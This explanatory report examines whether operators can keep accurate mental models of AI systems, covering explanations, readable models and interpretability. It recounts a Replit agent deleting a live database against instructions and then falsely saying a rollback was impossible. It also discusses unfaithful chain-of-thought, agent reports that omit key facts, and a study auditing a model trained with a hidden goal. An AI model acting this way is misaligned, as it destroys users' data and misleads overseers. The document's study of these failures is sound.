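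There are reasons to expect this effect to grow stronger with generative AI. The meta-analysis found the greatest harm when automation moved from analysing information to making choices, as generative AI does, and its users have even less training than the students in the laboratory. However, chatbot users can ask the system what it has been doing, which the students could not, and they may recover faster if the answer is accurate.

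Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, are more pessimistic about agents. They argue that agents weaken an operator's mental model because their workings are opaque, they adapt, and they delegate work to other agents. An agent that stores memories changes slightly from week to week, even if nobody updates it, so an operator's experience of it can go out of date. Delegation also speeds up the work, which leaves less time to step in before a failure has consequences. Richard and colleagues leave open how well people supervise such systems in practice, which would take experiments with human operators to answer. More dependable agents may also give people fewer chances to stay prepared, a problem that Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, calls the "automation conundrum".

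In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had to take over from an AI agent made by the company Replit while building an application with it. He described what happened in public posts. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When he asked about restoring the data, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

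This is one customer's account of an experiment, and the harm was small compared with Knight's losses. Replit's design was also much to blame, since the agent should not have been able to delete live data. But Lemkin faced a difficulty that the earlier operators did not. Knight's staff had to diagnose the problem themselves and got it wrong, whereas Lemkin was given a fluent but mistaken diagnosis by the system that had just failed. He recovered his data only because he tested that diagnosis.

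## Do explanations give people an accurate mental model?

An operator who has lost track of an AI-run system can ask for an explanation, as Lemkin did. The explanation may be the AI's description of its own reasoning, a screen showing the formula behind a decision, or a colleague's short lesson on how the system works. Researchers can test in several ways whether any of these makes the operator's mental model more accurate.

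Researchers can ask people to predict what the system will do. For example, an operator of the social media feed would look at the estimates for two new posts and predict which one the system will rank higher. This test is easy to score, but people can often pass it by guessing that the system will do whatever it did last time, so researchers need to compare predictions made with and without the explanation.

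Another way to test a mental model is to ask people what changing a setting would do, for example what would happen to heavily reported posts if the comment weight went from 5 to 15. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which asking people to manipulate a model revealed differences that a prediction test had not shown.

A third method is to plant errors and count how many people notice them, as Oertel and colleagues did with code. Of these methods, this one is the most like a real takeover, but people who know they are in an experiment probably check more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift.

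Finally, researchers can ask people to explain how the system works. The answers take longer to mark but reveal false beliefs that the researchers didn't think to ask about. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, people thought aloud while playing a word-guessing game with an AI. In a larger online study, players who won more often had better estimates of the AI's abilities, though they may have learned some of what they knew by winning.

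### Why feeling that one understands is a poor guide

People can overestimate how well they understand something, so asking them is an unreliable test, though a much easier one. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic evidence, from experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, and afterwards gave themselves lower ratings. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It is larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and experts have it too.

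One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know which button to press. Similarly, an operator who has changed the comment weight a hundred times knows how to change it, and can easily mistake this for knowing what the change does. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another cause, which is that people may believe they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI. This would fit the accountants at AccComp.

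Explanations of AI systems don't stop people from overestimating how well they understand them. In one experiment in the survey of user studies, people consistently lowered their estimate of their own understanding once they had to apply it. How easy people find an explanation is also a poor sign of how well they understand it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people rated explanations as easiest when they understood the information shown but did badly on questions about what was missing.

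### Teaching people how a music recommender works

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested in *Tell Me More?* whether a short lesson could give ordinary users a sound mental model of a system, and whether those users would then control it better. The researchers built an internet radio service called AuPair. A user started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs, asking for more or less of a style such as garage rock, or excluding a decade.

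All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on using these controls, and 30 of them had another 15 minutes on how the service worked. These 30 learned which features it extracted from audio files, where it found its descriptions of artists, and how it used the words in those descriptions to judge which artists were similar. Knowing this could help them steer a station better, for example by using a specific word like "Merseybeat" instead of a broad one like "oldies".

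Each of the six test questions gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and four possible actions. The more options a person felt able to rule out, the more points they could gain for a correct answer or lose for a wrong one. People who had taken the longer lesson scored higher, both right after it and after five days of using the radio at home.

Neither group's average score for understanding the service changed significantly over the five days. But using the service made people without the extra lesson more confident that they understood it. Their confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the other group's.

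The extra lesson clearly improved people's mental models, but the study doesn't show that it gave them better control. Only the listener can judge a personal radio station, so Kulesza and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the station had been worth the effort. The lesson made no significant difference to satisfaction. People whose test scores improved most during the five days were more likely to find the effort worthwhile, and perhaps more satisfied (p = 0.053), but improvement accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in these answers. Those people may simply have been more interested in the radio.

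A second study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), replaced the human teacher with written explanations and varied their soundness and completeness. Soundness is how truthful each part of an explanation is, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. "The feed favours posts that people are likely to comment on" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out likes and the report penalty. "The feed removes posts with many reports, then sorts the rest by likes and comments" covers likes, comments and reports but is unsound, because the feed adds them into one score.

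The new recommender chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees, which are branching sets of rules. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the actual trees, while the least sound replaced them with a single rule about one feature, such as loudness. The more complete explanations showed more of the similar listeners and included a chart of the whole process.

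Kulesza and colleagues gave each of 17 people explanations with one of four combinations of soundness and completeness. People with the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the four highest scores, while most of those with moderate ones were near the bottom. The researchers had expected moderate explanations to work best because the fullest ones might overwhelm people. People with sound but incomplete explanations also did badly, and they spent much of their time on the complicated trees and looked less often at other material. People with complete but oversimplified explanations had the second-highest average score but trusted the explanations least. One of them couldn't understand why the recommender kept returning to loudness.

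No one understood the system fully. The best score was 8.4 out of 10, and every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of a singer's voice. Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. But completeness clearly mattered in at least one real case, at Tencent, where a truthful account of the ranking formula would have left out the quota system that was altering the weights.

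### A visible formula for apartment prices

An explanation can help people predict a system's behavior without improving their decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a statistical model. Some saw a formula with two features, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw a formula with eight features or only the model's predictions. All of these groups saw the same predictions, so any difference between them had to come from the presentation.

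As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw no formula and believed the model used eight features. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because its prices were better than their own on average.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula ignored how few bedrooms there were, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 and the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula could have worked this out, but they corrected the price less than people who could not see it. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly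 in how far they departed from the model's price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the cause was information overload, meaning that the formula took up attention people would otherwise have given to the apartment. Two later experiments fit this idea. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a visible formula then corrected the errors as well as anyone else. In the fourth, a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual improved the estimates of the people who read it, and essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

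Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's price before giving their own, and those with the formula guessed the inflated figure more accurately. The fourth experiment left out the first guess, but people who saw the formula without a warning still did worse, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

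Overload is plausible but unproven. The formula in the fourth experiment had only two features, which is little to take in. A warning that points to the problem might also help people who missed it for another reason, such as not questioning a formula that seemed sensible.

The visible formula did help the researchers, who read it, found the model's weakness and used that weakness to design the odd apartments. They had time to study the formula and a reason to look for flaws, whereas participants were pricing one apartment after another. Rules that people can read directly may therefore be more useful to an engineer investigating a system than to an operator approving its decisions.

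Designers can also limit overload by revealing detail gradually. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who opened further details at their own pace took in much more than people who read a summary, while reporting about the same mental effort. People who received all the details at once did not consistently criticise the system better than those with a summary. Participants still preferred the summaries because they found them comfortable.

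### Does an AI's account of itself match its behaviour?

The formula on the screen produced the apartment prices, but a language model's explanation of an answer is more generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached that answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if it seems right to the reader. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) repeats a warning from earlier work that plausible but unfaithful explanations can give people a faulty mental model and unwarranted trust.

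Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One way to test whether this reasoning is faithful is to add a misleading hint to a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C without mentioning the professor, many researchers count the reasoning as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, however, based on tests with fairly small models, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Even if that is right, an operator trying to find out why the system changed its answer would still need to know about the hint.

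Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself, and *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut a chain of thought short, reworded it or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning probably did little to produce it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that even when given ordinary questions, models sometimes justified answers that came from a bias they never mentioned. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were generally more faithful but still did this.

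An imperfect explanation may still help someone predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other AI models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

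gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation has removed 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 30 per cent. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those of a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models can draw on some information about their own workings. But the advantage was only 2 to 4 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply.

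Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Someone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight ahead again.

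People seem to benefit less than AI predictors do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

AI judges in the same study improved by about 15 to 30 percentage points on average, though part of that may be because they could decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge agreed with them only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The gains Mayne and colleagues report are therefore good evidence that explanations contain useful information, but weak evidence that people can use it.

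### Explanations that persuade

People may accept a flawed explanation because its conclusion seems right. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's judgement of whether the behaviour in a scene was morally acceptable, along with the AI's explanation. They had planted errors in most of the explanations, and asked each person whether theirs contained one.

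| Planted error | People who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step or fact | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust fell when the reasoning was bad, so people were not simply credulous. But most of them missed omissions, which were also the most common error that Park and colleagues found in untampered AI reasoning. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but did not change how much they trusted the AI. Trust mostly followed agreement with the verdict (r = 0.82). The question's wording prompted people to consider whether there was an error, so a hurried operator might notice even fewer errors.

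Omissions are a particular danger when an AI agent reports on its own work. An agent could truthfully write that it had increased comments on the feed by 20 per cent, but leave out that it did this by cutting the report penalty. A reader who didn't already know about the penalty would have little reason to ask, because nothing in the agent's account is contradictory.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and paid them extra for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong. Each row of the table represents about 25 people.

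| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that only the arguments for and against genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy, and made people accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. Summaries helped slightly with both right and wrong answers. Each figure for wrong answers is based on roughly 100 judgements, so the differences between those figures could also be due to chance. The clearest finding is that people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever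 they read.

People were also poor judges of which explanation showed how the AI had reached its answer. In 83 per cent of cases, they said the one-sided arguments helped them understand this, compared with 56.5 per cent for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments after seeing the answer, so they couldn't have been a record of how the first model reached it.

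Palod and colleagues report similar findings from two earlier studies. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. In a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read a language model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy.

### When explanations do help

Explanations help most when they contain a rule that the system will apply again. In Hong and Roth's study, participants often predicted well when they could match a follow-up question to a criterion in the explanation. They gained little when the question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Persuasive details sometimes misled them. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and workers in more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred how the model would answer a question about police officers.

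The effect of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. Among participants in Palod's study who said they knew the answer to a problem, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80 per cent of the time, and no explanation improved on that. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time were right 47 per cent of the time with the answer alone and 64 per cent with arguments for and against. These groups are small, but the pattern is plausible, since someone with partial knowledge can follow up an objection they would not have thought of themselves.

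Some explanations help because they make an answer easier to check. Fok and Weld (2024), cited by Palod and colleagues, argue that explanations rarely let a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and that they are useful mainly when they help the person verify the answer. A study by Kim and colleagues (2025), which Palod and colleagues also cite, fits this view. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but links to sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanations reduced their reliance on wrong ones. When checking is already easy, the form of the explanation may hardly matter. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display an AI's reasoning, people judged simple questions correctly about 90% of the time with either diagrams or plain text.

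The operator of the feed would find it almost impossible to check a claim like "I improved the quality of engagement". Comparing "I cut the report penalty from 20 to 4 at 3 a.m." with the settings log takes seconds, whether or not the agent has described its own reasoning faithfully. Similarly, when Lemkin's agent claimed that a rollback was impossible, he could check by trying one. It is much harder to check whether a change was wise. Finding out what the lower penalty did to users might take a controlled experiment lasting weeks.

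## Can the system's decision logic be made readable?

A system has inspectable logic when its operators can read its decision rules and trace a result through them directly, so they don't have to trust anyone's account of the decision. In the feed with posts A and B, the last step is inspectable because anyone who has the estimates can redo the sum. But the estimates come from a model that nobody can read this way. Any explanation of that model has to be produced separately and may not match it.

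Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched its model in every case could replace the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model 90 per cent of the time, the reader can't tell which 10 per cent of cases it gets wrong.

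Rudin also denied that readable models are usually less accurate. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score that draws on more than 130 pieces of information to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin cited a three-line rule that was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reasoned that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

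Her evidence is strongest where the data are already meaningful facts, such as age or previous offences. Running a feed involves assessing text, pictures and video, which neural networks do far better than any short list of rules. Zachary Lipton warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a simple kind of model, such as a weighted sum, can be unreadable if it has thousands of obscure inputs. People who can read a formula may still use it badly, as the people pricing apartments did.

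In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made the more basic objection that careful evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation of the mechanism. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But tests of accuracy can miss things, as a model for pneumonia patients shows.

### A model that doctors could correct

In the mid-1990s, American researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data found that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

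The pattern was real because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. If a hospital had relied on the prediction to send these patients home, they would have lost that treatment. The network had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could find it there or be sure what else the network had learned, so the project did not use the network on patients. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would have made the pattern look correct.

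Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They trained a readable model directly, in this form:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of factors

Each f is a graph showing how much one factor raises or lowers the score. The model can learn a graph of any shape, including, for instance, a sudden rise in risk at a certain age. It only adds the graphs together, so a doctor can examine them one at a time. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored about 0.86, slightly above a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

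The new model also learned the asthma rule and similar ones for chest pain and heart disease. This time doctors could see the rules and correct them by redrawing a graph or setting it to zero. Deleting asthma from the data before training might not have worked as well, because the model could have attached the same effect to something that often accompanies asthma.

Readers still had to know how hospitals treat asthma to recognise that the rule was dangerous, and without that knowledge they might have mistaken it for a medical discovery.

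### Copying a network into a decision tree

Sometimes a company already has a neural network that works well and wants a readable version of it. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), copies a network's policy (its choice of action in each situation) into a decision tree. For a ball game, one step in the tree might check whether the ball is to the left of the paddle.

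The procedure has four steps:

1. Let the network play, and record each situation and the action it chose.
2. Train a tree to make the same choices.
3. Let the tree play, and ask the network what it would have done in the situations the tree reached. The tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, so it needs examples of how to recover from them.
4. Add those examples and train a new tree, giving most weight to the situations where a wrong move costs most. Repeat, and keep the tree that plays best.

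The weighting matters because a tree can contain only a limited number of questions. In the video game Pong, moving the wrong way while the ball is far off does little harm, but the same mistake just before the ball arrives loses the point.

The trees performed as well as the original networks on three small control problems. Bastani and colleagues also proved mathematically that the tree for a simplified version of Pong never loses, which would be very hard to prove for a network. But the tree for a version closer to the original Atari game had 769 nodes, which a computer can check but a person can't keep in mind.

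Copying the network into a tree has other drawbacks. The tree needs inputs that people can name, so the researchers gave it the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the raw picture. A social media post has few such inputs. The tree also copies the network's choices, including its errors, but not the estimates of future reward behind them. Engineers have to make a new tree whenever they retrain the network.

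Operators can read the logic that makes the decisions if the tree replaces the network. If the network still runs the system, the tree is only an explanation of it, with the weakness Rudin identified.

### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

A third method is to have an AI write the rule as a short program. The program makes the daily decisions, so people can read the logic behind them even if the AI itself is impossible to read. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google did this for its data centres.

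Google's scheduling system, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. Each job needs processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one but has plenty of the other, it can't accept more jobs, and Google calls the unused resource "stranded". Borg first finds the machines that can run a job, then uses a scoring rule to help choose among them.

AlphaEvolve is an agent that improves programs by trial and selection. Engineers supply a working program, mark the part to improve and write a test to score each new version. Language models propose changes to the code, and the best-scoring versions go into a database that the models draw on for their next proposals. For Borg, the agent started from the scoring rule already in use. The test was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centres.

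The rule it found fits on one line. Let c be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and let m be the same fraction for memory:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

If a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it, Borg picks the one with the highest score.

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
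| 1 | 8 | 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 64 GB | 0.80 | 0.25 | −4.56 |
| 3 | 40 | 160 GB | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Machine 2 comes last because the job would leave it with one free core and 48 GB of memory that few other jobs could use. This result comes from the last two terms of the formula, which together equal 2 when the job takes the same fraction of each resource and grow as the fractions diverge. The first two terms rank the emptier machine higher, so machine 3 places above machine 1.

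An engineer can learn a lot from one line like this. The rule spreads balanced jobs onto emptier machines, which may surprise someone used to filling the fullest machine first. The published code would also divide by zero if a job requested no memory, so an engineer would want to know whether that can happen. The code also calls the two fractions "residuals", which suggests what is left over, but they measure what the job would take.

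Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the agent had not seen, found that it beat the existing rule, and introduced it across all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulation. On average, the rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. It had been in use for more than a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

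Google could have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose machines. Novikov and colleagues say the company preferred AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, qualities they call essential in such an important system. They give no figures for this comparison, and they did not test whether engineers fix faults faster with the readable rule. Still, the case is some evidence that a company can get readable logic without giving up performance.

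The rule was also unusually safe to replace because it only ranks machines that Borg has already approved. A bad score could waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine that can't run it. Engineers can't tell from the formula why this balance of terms suits Google. The agent fitted the formula to Google's jobs and machines, and if those change, engineers will have to test it again.

Some of AlphaEvolve's other results are longer. It can rewrite hundreds of lines at a time, and its search for faster matrix multiplication took 15 rounds of changes to several parts of a program. Engineers can make the search favour readable programs by having a language model grade each candidate for simplicity. When AlphaEvolve improved part of a chip design, it wrote the change in the language hardware engineers already use, and they checked it. It also sped up low-level code that another program had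 generated, and human experts had to confirm that the result was correct for every possible input.

### What X's staff can read

The social network X keeps a readable formula at the end of its ranking system but uses a neural network for most of the earlier processing. In the notes to its May 2026 code release, X (2026) reported that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that staff devise, such as how often a user has replied to an author. A network based on the Grok language model now uses each user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict 15 possible reactions to a post, including a reply, a block and a report.

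The system then combines the predictions in a weighted sum, as in the three-weight feed. The rules around this sum are readable. Some remove posts that are old, already seen or from blocked accounts, and another lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly. The network scores each post independently of the other candidates, so an engineer can rerun one post alone and expect the same predictions.

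Staff can therefore explain how the predictions became a ranking, but can't tell from the network why it predicted a reply. They may also struggle to notice what the network leaves out. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's head of product, as saying in July that data on which users follow each other was "missing from the algo". As a result, people saw fewer friends in their replies, which felt "more like a battleground". X added a boost for these accounts. The May release had listed mutual-follow scores among the data it fetched for posts, so a reader could easily have assumed that the ranking already used them.

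Outsiders had doubted how much they could learn from the code for X's algorithm. Commenting on a January release, the German research institute Leibniz-HBI noted in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that the role of the Grok model remained unclear. On 13 August, X published much more, including its filters and weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like.

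These weights keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread by Mick, an outsider who reads each release with Claude's help, lists the penalty for a predicted "not interested" response as 43.2 points in August, 47.52 in late September, 52.272 in mid-October and 55.72 in December. The first two increases are exactly 10 per cent each, which looks deliberate. Anyone can see from the code that the penalty rose, but not why X raised it or what happened to the feed. Mick also couldn't tell whether one new rule was active, because a switch that controls it isn't public, though X's staff can presumably check it.

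### LinkedIn's written policies

LinkedIn has a similar division between opaque models and readable controls, but its staff put more of their intentions into ordinary language. The company replaced a set of separate systems for finding posts, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026). *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes the new method, in which a version of Meta's LLaMA 3 turns each member and each post into a list of numbers. The system compares these lists to select 2,000 posts from hundreds of millions. A second model then ranks the posts by processing more than a thousand of the member's past interactions in order, according to VentureBeat's *How LinkedIn replaced five feed retrieval systems with one LLM model*.

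Nobody can read either step as a set of rules. But Tim Jurka, a vice-president of engineering at LinkedIn, told Software Engineering Daily that product managers write policies describing what makes a post timely, insightful or inauthentic. Each policy is a text file in the same version-control system as the code, so staff can see who changed a sentence and when. An AI assistant applies the policy to sample posts and shows its judgements to a manager. If the manager disagrees, the assistant revises the policy's wording.

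A product manager can read and edit such a file without knowing how the ranking model works. In Jurka's description, however, the policies serve mainly to judge what the feed selects. A policy might state that the feed should favour original advice, and staff would learn from the samples that it doesn't. But they couldn't find the cause by reading the policy, because the policy didn't determine what the feed selected.

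| | X | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| How the system predicts reactions | A neural network | A neural network |
| How it combines the predictions | Published weights | Weights that differ for each user |
| Where staff state what they want | Weights and filters | Written policies, among other controls |
| What they can trace exactly | The final sum and the filters | Changes to the policy text |

The personal weights make LinkedIn's scoring harder to summarise, because a job seeker and a marketer get different weights for the same reactions. *360Brew* (2025), another LinkedIn research project, describes ranking tasks to a model in plain-language prompts, so product designers can change a task by rewriting the prompt. Being able to read the prompt doesn't guarantee that they can predict how the model will respond.

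LinkedIn's engineers used to investigate a poor recommendation by checking the model's coefficients to see which inputs had mattered most. Jurka says they can now ask the model why it recommended something, and calls the change "somewhat magical". Asking is faster, but the engineers now read an explanation of the logic, which may not be faithful, instead of part of the logic itself.

### Where reading stops helping

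Facebook's 2018 change showed that staff can know every weight and still not foresee the effects. The engineer who led Instagram's move to algorithmic ranking in 2016 argued in about 2022 in Future, a magazine from the investment firm a16z, that publishing ranking models reveals little about what they do. The models contain billions of weights, and studying them is "like hoping to understand psychology by examining individual brain cells". Instagram's teams relied on controlled experiments instead. The argument still applies to the opaque parts of X and LinkedIn. It applies less well to a readable weight or filter, which an engineer can at least use to decide which experiment to run.

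Readable parts can also combine in ways nobody intended. At LinkedIn, a product manager may revise a policy while an engineer changes the model that the policy is meant to judge. Jurka says that more controls require more coordination, and that the company has built AI agents to help. He gives the example of a 20-step process in which each step works 99.5 per cent of the time. He exaggerates in calling the whole process useless, but about one run in ten would fail even though each step looked reliable on its own.

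The volume of code can also make it hard to review. The X release that Mick read in December contained about 15,000 new lines in 211 files. An engineer reviewing 400 lines an hour would need more than 37 hours to read it, and the next release might arrive before they finished. When an AI writes the code, a company can accumulate readable logic much faster than people read it, which is one source of cognitive debt. Google avoided this with its scheduling rule because engineers had only one line to read, however many failed programs the agent discarded.

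How much performance a readable system loses depends on the task. The pneumonia model and the scheduling rule lost no measurable performance, and both worked with a limited number of meaningful quantities. X and LinkedIn have not published a comparison between their neural networks and the best readable model they could build, so the loss for a large feed is unknown. A company can still keep the final weights, limits and filters readable while a network makes the predictions. An operator would then know how the system uses a prediction, even without knowing how the network produced it.

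### Reading the network itself

Some researchers are trying to make the network readable too. They look for patterns in its internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, then trace how one pattern leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the standard school method, so an operator who had only that explanation would have misunderstood how the model reached its answer.

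This kind of tracing gave the researchers a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. A specialist might spend that long on a serious incident, but a feed makes far too many decisions for anyone to examine them routinely.

Access to a model's internals can also help people audit it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the one that could only talk to the model failed. The successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone.

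The tool closest to everyday use is a probe, a small detector that researchers train to recognise one thing in a network's internal activity, such as a harmful request. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that simple probes recognised harmful requests better than a method meant to break the activity down into readable ideas. Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) that existing probes became unreliable when conversations were much longer than their training examples. They redesigned the probes, and Google put probes informed by this work into its public Gemini models to detect misuse.

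A feed's operators could use a probe in the same way, for example to count how many highly ranked posts the network represents as quarrels. If the count rose suddenly, they would know that something had changed, perhaps before users complained. To find the cause, they would still have to check the weights, the filters and the latest version of the model.

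## Can the system's behaviour be made easy to learn?

People can work with an AI they can't read if its behaviour is learnable, meaning regular and stable enough to predict after some experience. A cook, for example, may know that an oven burns whatever sits at the back left without knowing anything about its wiring. The operators of the feed can't read the network that estimates how many people will report a post, but if it always underestimates reports on posts about football, they can learn to check those posts. They will learn very little from experience if the network's mistakes have no pattern, or if the pattern changes every month.

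### Learning where an AI goes wrong

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well people learn what they call an AI's "error boundary", the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Participants played a game about an assembly line, in which an AI called Marvin classified each object as defective or not. The player could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16. The button always gave the right answer but earned nothing. If Marvin is right 80 per cent of the time, a player who accepts everything breaks even (80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0), so the only way to make money is to learn when Marvin is wrong. The researchers chose the defective objects at random, so players could not learn to spot them on their own.

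For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then mistakenly trusted it on small blue ones, and took about half the game to work out that colour was irrelevant.

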